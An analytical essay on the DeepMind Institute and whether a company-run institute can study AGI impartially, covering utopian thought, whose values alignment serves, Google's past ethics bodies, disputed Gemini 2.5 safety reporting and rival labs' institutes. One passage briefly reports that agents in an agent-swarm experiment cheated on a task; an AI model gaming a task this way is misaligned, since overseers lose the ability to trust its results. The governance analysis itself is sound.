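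Much of this is compatible with a pragmatic utopianism. A city could use a vision of the future to help choose experiments, such as a four-day week or a new kind of school, then keep what worked and drop the rest. AGI also somewhat weakens Popper's alternative, which assumed that a society could choose to change slowly. If AGI transforms work, science and education within a few years, people will face a large and perhaps irreversible change even if no utopian planned it. If they then declined to choose a direction, whoever was building and selling the systems would choose it for them.

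Isaiah Berlin's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if everyone were patient and well-meaning. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, he argued that genuine values conflict, so no society can realise all of them fully. More liberty can mean less equality, and mercy can conflict with justice. AGI could remove conflicts that come from scarcity, for example by making medicine cheap enough for everyone, but it couldn't remove conflicts between the values themselves. Suppose an AGI could predict which career would make a 16-year-old happiest. If she always followed such advice, her life might be happier but less her own. More computing power would improve the prediction, but it wouldn't settle whether she should follow it.

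Berlin's argument rules out a perfect society but not a better one, which gives Cave a reason to aim for the conditions for a better society instead of a finished design. Robert Nozick took this idea further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), proposing a framework in which people could form communities with very different ways of life and leave any they disliked. Under such a framework, one community might let AGI run almost everything, while another might keep it out of schools.

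### Who chooses the goal?

In a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel argued that the hardest part of alignment may be deciding whose values an AI system should follow, rather than making it follow them. According to the Huxiu article, he also thinks current methods fit some moral theories better than others. Training a system to maximise a score suits utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total good, more than it suits theories about rights or virtues, so engineers could favour one philosophy without meaning to. Gabriel opposes imposing a single set of values on everyone because reasonable people disagree about morality.

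He and other researchers at Google DeepMind later tested one way to choose fairly. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues had people play a game in which groups harvested trees, with some members working much richer fields than others. Each player chose a rule for an AI assistant, which could either maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off member. Players who didn't yet know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than players who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their field.

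This is encouraging because it suggests people can agree on a rule that doesn't simply serve their own interests. But the researchers wrote the two rules. In real decisions about AGI, whoever wrote the options would have much of the power, and people can't easily forget whether they own shares in an AI company.

At present, the companies that build the models make many of these choices. Amodei (2024), who leads one of these companies, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. The rest of the essay describes how good the future could be. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep people safe from it. If the public believes that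 claim, it has little reason to discuss goals.

Even Nozick's framework has this problem, because something has to stop communities from attacking each other and guarantee that people can leave them. If an AGI did this job, its instructions would apply to everyone, including communities that had chosen to live without it. Those communities would need a say in the instructions before the AGI started, because they might not be able to change them later.

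## Can a company's own institute study that company's technology impartially?

The DeepMind Institute wants the public to debate the choices of several companies, including the one it belongs to. Its authors can still do honest and useful work. But outsiders can't see what the institute decides not to publish, and Google's record with ethics bodies gives them some reason to worry about that.

### Reasons for doubt

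Senior figures at Google and Alphabet direct the institute. Its editor, Legg, co-wrote at least two of the essays, so he was judging his own work. The institute also published Hassabis's plan for testing frontier models, which his own company's models would have to undergo.

Many of the institute's subjects affect Alphabet's profits. An automation tax, a compulsory test or a limit on opaque serial depth could each cost the company money. Even a general belief that AGI is near has commercial value because it helps justify spending on data centres. Constantin notes that, a month before the launch, a DeepMind executive tied AI spending to self-improving machines.

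The disclaimer says the essays aren't Google's official view, but the DeepMind Institute's home page promotes them as "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field." The company therefore gets some credit for the essays without having to stand by them.

An institute's published research can be biased even if every author is honest. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with US regulators with the versions in medical journals. The regulators had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Of the 51 trials that were published, 48 (94%) looked positive, because most of the disappointing trials were left out and others were given a favourable spin. Turner could show this only because the regulators had a full list of trials. Outsiders can't check the institute's work in the same way, because they have no list of the essays it turned down or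 the subjects it chose not to cover.

One possible example is opaque serial depth, Google DeepMind's own measure, which may be too lenient on text diffusion models. Google DeepMind released such a model, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. There is no sign that the researchers designed the measure to favour it, and a limit on depth would restrict Google's other designs too. But an independent reviewer would probably have asked about the connection.

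### What insiders can add

The best argument for a company institute is that Google's staff can study models before release and see how much AI speeds up the company's own research, which outsiders can hardly measure. Shah and Dragan also know from their jobs which safeguards are practical. An outside institute might be more impartial, but it would often have to guess about these things.

So far, the institute has made little visible use of this advantage. Most of its essays are arguments about policy or philosophy that a well-read outsider could have written. Even the experiment with 100 mathematician agents ran on a model available outside the company.

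Named authors are another point in its favour. Readers can look up what Jacobs or Genewein has written elsewhere, and an author who distorts the evidence risks their professional reputation. Outside authors also have less to lose by disagreeing with Google. Cambridge pays Cave's salary, though his research centre has links to the company. It was a planned partner of DeepMind's ethics unit in 2017, and its associate director, Henry Shevlin, took a job as a philosopher at Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Such links are common in a small field and don't discredit Cave's essay, but they mean that some outside authors are less independent of the company than others.

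The home page lists no funder, but the site uses Google DeepMind's web domain and Google's privacy policy and terms, so Google presumably pays for the institute. The page also gives no information about who reviews essays, or whether Google's lawyers or press office see them before publication.

None of the essays is known to criticise a decision by Google. The essay on the agent swarm probably comes closest, since the agents that cheated ran on Google's model. An institute that existed only for publicity would be unlikely to choose that subject. Still, publishing a flaw in a model is easier than publishing an argument that the company released a model too early.

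### Google's earlier ethics bodies

Google and DeepMind have set up several bodies to examine the ethics of their work.

| Started | Body | Outside members | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ethics board agreed when Google bought DeepMind | Never named | It published no reports |
| 2016 | Independent review panel for DeepMind's health work | All | It closed after Google took over the health work in 2018 |
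| 2017 | DeepMind Ethics & Society | Six unpaid fellows | It no longer exists under that name |
| 2019 | Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Eight | Google cancelled it after nine days |

DeepMind Ethics & Society resembled the new institute most. It planned to publish research on bias, the economic effects of automation and the values of intelligent systems. The Verge Today (2017) reported that it began with eight full-time staff and hoped to have about 25 within a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of its fellows. It also planned to partner with the AI Now Institute, which in November 2026 published a critical report on the governance of Google DeepMind and its rivals, so working with a company evidently doesn't have to stop an outside group from criticizing it.

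The health panel came closest to real oversight. Its members published annual reports, and in 2018 they raised concerns about DeepMind's ties to its parent company and the risk of monopoly power. Later that year, Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended.

The 2019 council failed for a different reason. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights, among other things. Google dissolved the council before it met, so this case is little evidence of whether the company tolerates criticism. All four bodies, however, depended on the company's willingness to keep them going.

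DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence than this, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, but Google ended the talks in 2021 (The Verge Today, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*). The institute's directors therefore can't promise that it will survive if Alphabet changes its mind.

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute with managers, who had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said it had fired her. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was reluctant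 to release research that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. It is unclear whether the publication rules apply to the institute's essays.

### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, about 60 British lawmakers from several parties accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" over its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accusation appeared in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), written by PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks and to disclose whether outsiders such as governments took part in testing.

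The model became available on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later, Google published a six-page model card, a summary of how the model was built and tested. According to the campaigners' timeline, Google added on 28 April that outside testers had been involved but didn't name them. A longer report came in late June.

The lawmakers asked for a definition of "deployment" that covered any model open to the public, a timetable for future safety reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their work. The definition mattered because Google had called the March release experimental. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, Google could argue that its report wasn't late. The lawmakers anticipated this argument and said that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

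Google DeepMind answered that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its commitments. Its spokesperson said the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This confirmed, five months after the release, that the government had been involved. But the spokesperson named no other testers and gave no dates, so the statement didn't show that the government had tested the model before the public could use it.

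PauseAI says Google broke only the spirit of its promise to test before deployment, but explicitly broke its promise to disclose any government role. The second charge seems stronger, because Google had refused to answer when journalists asked. But other companies also disclosed little. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

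The institute didn't exist at the time, and its authors weren't responsible for the delay. But the company had made a voluntary promise and then decided for itself what the key word meant. The institute's promise of open debate is also voluntary, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

### Two researchers who left

On 14 September 2026, two days before the launch, Bilal Chughtai announced on X that he had resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AGI safety. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out. Chughtai had left in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

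Chughtai argued that capabilities were advancing faster than alignment research, and asked companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate their pace. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Josh Engels had also left the laboratory's safety team about three weeks earlier to work at METR. Engels had enjoyed his job at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wanted to study, among other things, whether existing safeguards are adequate.

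According to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, both men's complaint was about the whole industry, and Chughtai remained optimistic that safe development was possible. Neither is reported to have accused Google of suppressing research. Some researchers speak out without leaving their companies. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said publicly that week that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

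The resignations weaken the argument from access, because some people with inside knowledge have decided they can do more elsewhere. They also suggest a test of the institute's openness. Legg is open to a slowdown, so the test is whether the institute would publish an essay, by Chughtai or by someone who still works there, arguing that Google in particular should slow down.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI do it

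Anthropic set up its own institute six months earlier, on 11 March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) calls it a business unit. The Decoder reports that it has around 30 staff, drawn from three existing research teams. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Strategic Futures team, which publishes a blog called Intelligence Age. Ball (2026) says in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts convey only their authors' views, which is much the same disclaimer that Google's institute gives.

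| | DeepMind Institute | Anthropic Institute | OpenAI's Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Not stated, presumably Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who is in charge | Three Google and Alphabet executives, with Legg as editor | Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder | Dean Ball, who reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer |
| Access | Depends on each author's job | Promises to use information only developers have | Members are employees, but the blog mostly discusses policy and society |
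| Outsiders | Can publish essays | Academics have joined as staff | Ball keeps a fellowship at an outside think tank |

None of the three institutes is funded or led independently of its company. Google's seems the most open to outside authors. Anthropic's has the clearest plan to publish inside information, and Anthropic says it will report "candidly" on what the company learns. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed that access to inside information doesn't guarantee its publication.

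OpenAI's team is the most openly tied to company policy. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that OpenAI had created the team to shape frontier AI policy within the company. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, the team is in the Global Affairs department and operates "like an internal think tank".

Companies can also pay outsiders to do the research. Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI has given grants to think tanks across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. Google DeepMind and its partners announced a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety in June. Grants give researchers more distance from the company, but the company still chooses the recipients, who may hope for another grant.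 One OpenAI-funded project will develop a framework for a "Right to AI". Broader access to AI may well help people, and it would also give OpenAI more customers.

A company's legal structure determines who can overrule its executives when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic went public in November, and an independent trust will be able to appoint most of its directors, though the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Google DeepMind has no such trust. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity from its certificate of incorporation and Google DeepMind's from the "About" page of its website, which the company can rewrite.

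Formal powers can fail too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors revolted. He returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

### Which safeguards reduce bias?

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsors can influence a result in ways these measures miss, for example by comparing a drug with a weak alternative.

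Essays leave more room for judgement than trials do, so their conclusions could depend more on who funds them. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The industry may have sought out scientists who already agreed with it, so money didn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Google could get the same effect by hiring people who are enthusiastic about AGI. Tobacco is an extreme case, though, and Google's researchers openly discuss the dangers of their product.

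Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but a weak one. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest, perhaps because they felt the warning made it acceptable. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. The institute's disclaimer is weaker still, because it states whose opinion an essay expresses but not what the author or Google might gain from it.

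Registering a study in advance seems to work better. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, but registration makes it much harder to pick the most flattering result once the data are in. The institute could register experiments such as the agent swarm, though not an essay on utopia.

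The most useful model may be the Health Effects Institute, which has studied air pollution in the United States since 1980. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency share the cost, usually about equally. One committee of scientists chooses the projects, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors. In the late 1990s, industry groups disputed two major studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Because carmakers had helped pay for the reanalysis, it was hard for them to dismiss it as their opponents' work.

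This arrangement needs a second funder with different interests, so Google would find it hard to copy alone. Google could adopt the separate review committee much sooner. Outside reviewers could have the final say on essays about rules that would affect Google, and publish their reasons for any rejection. Legg could remain the editor for everything else.
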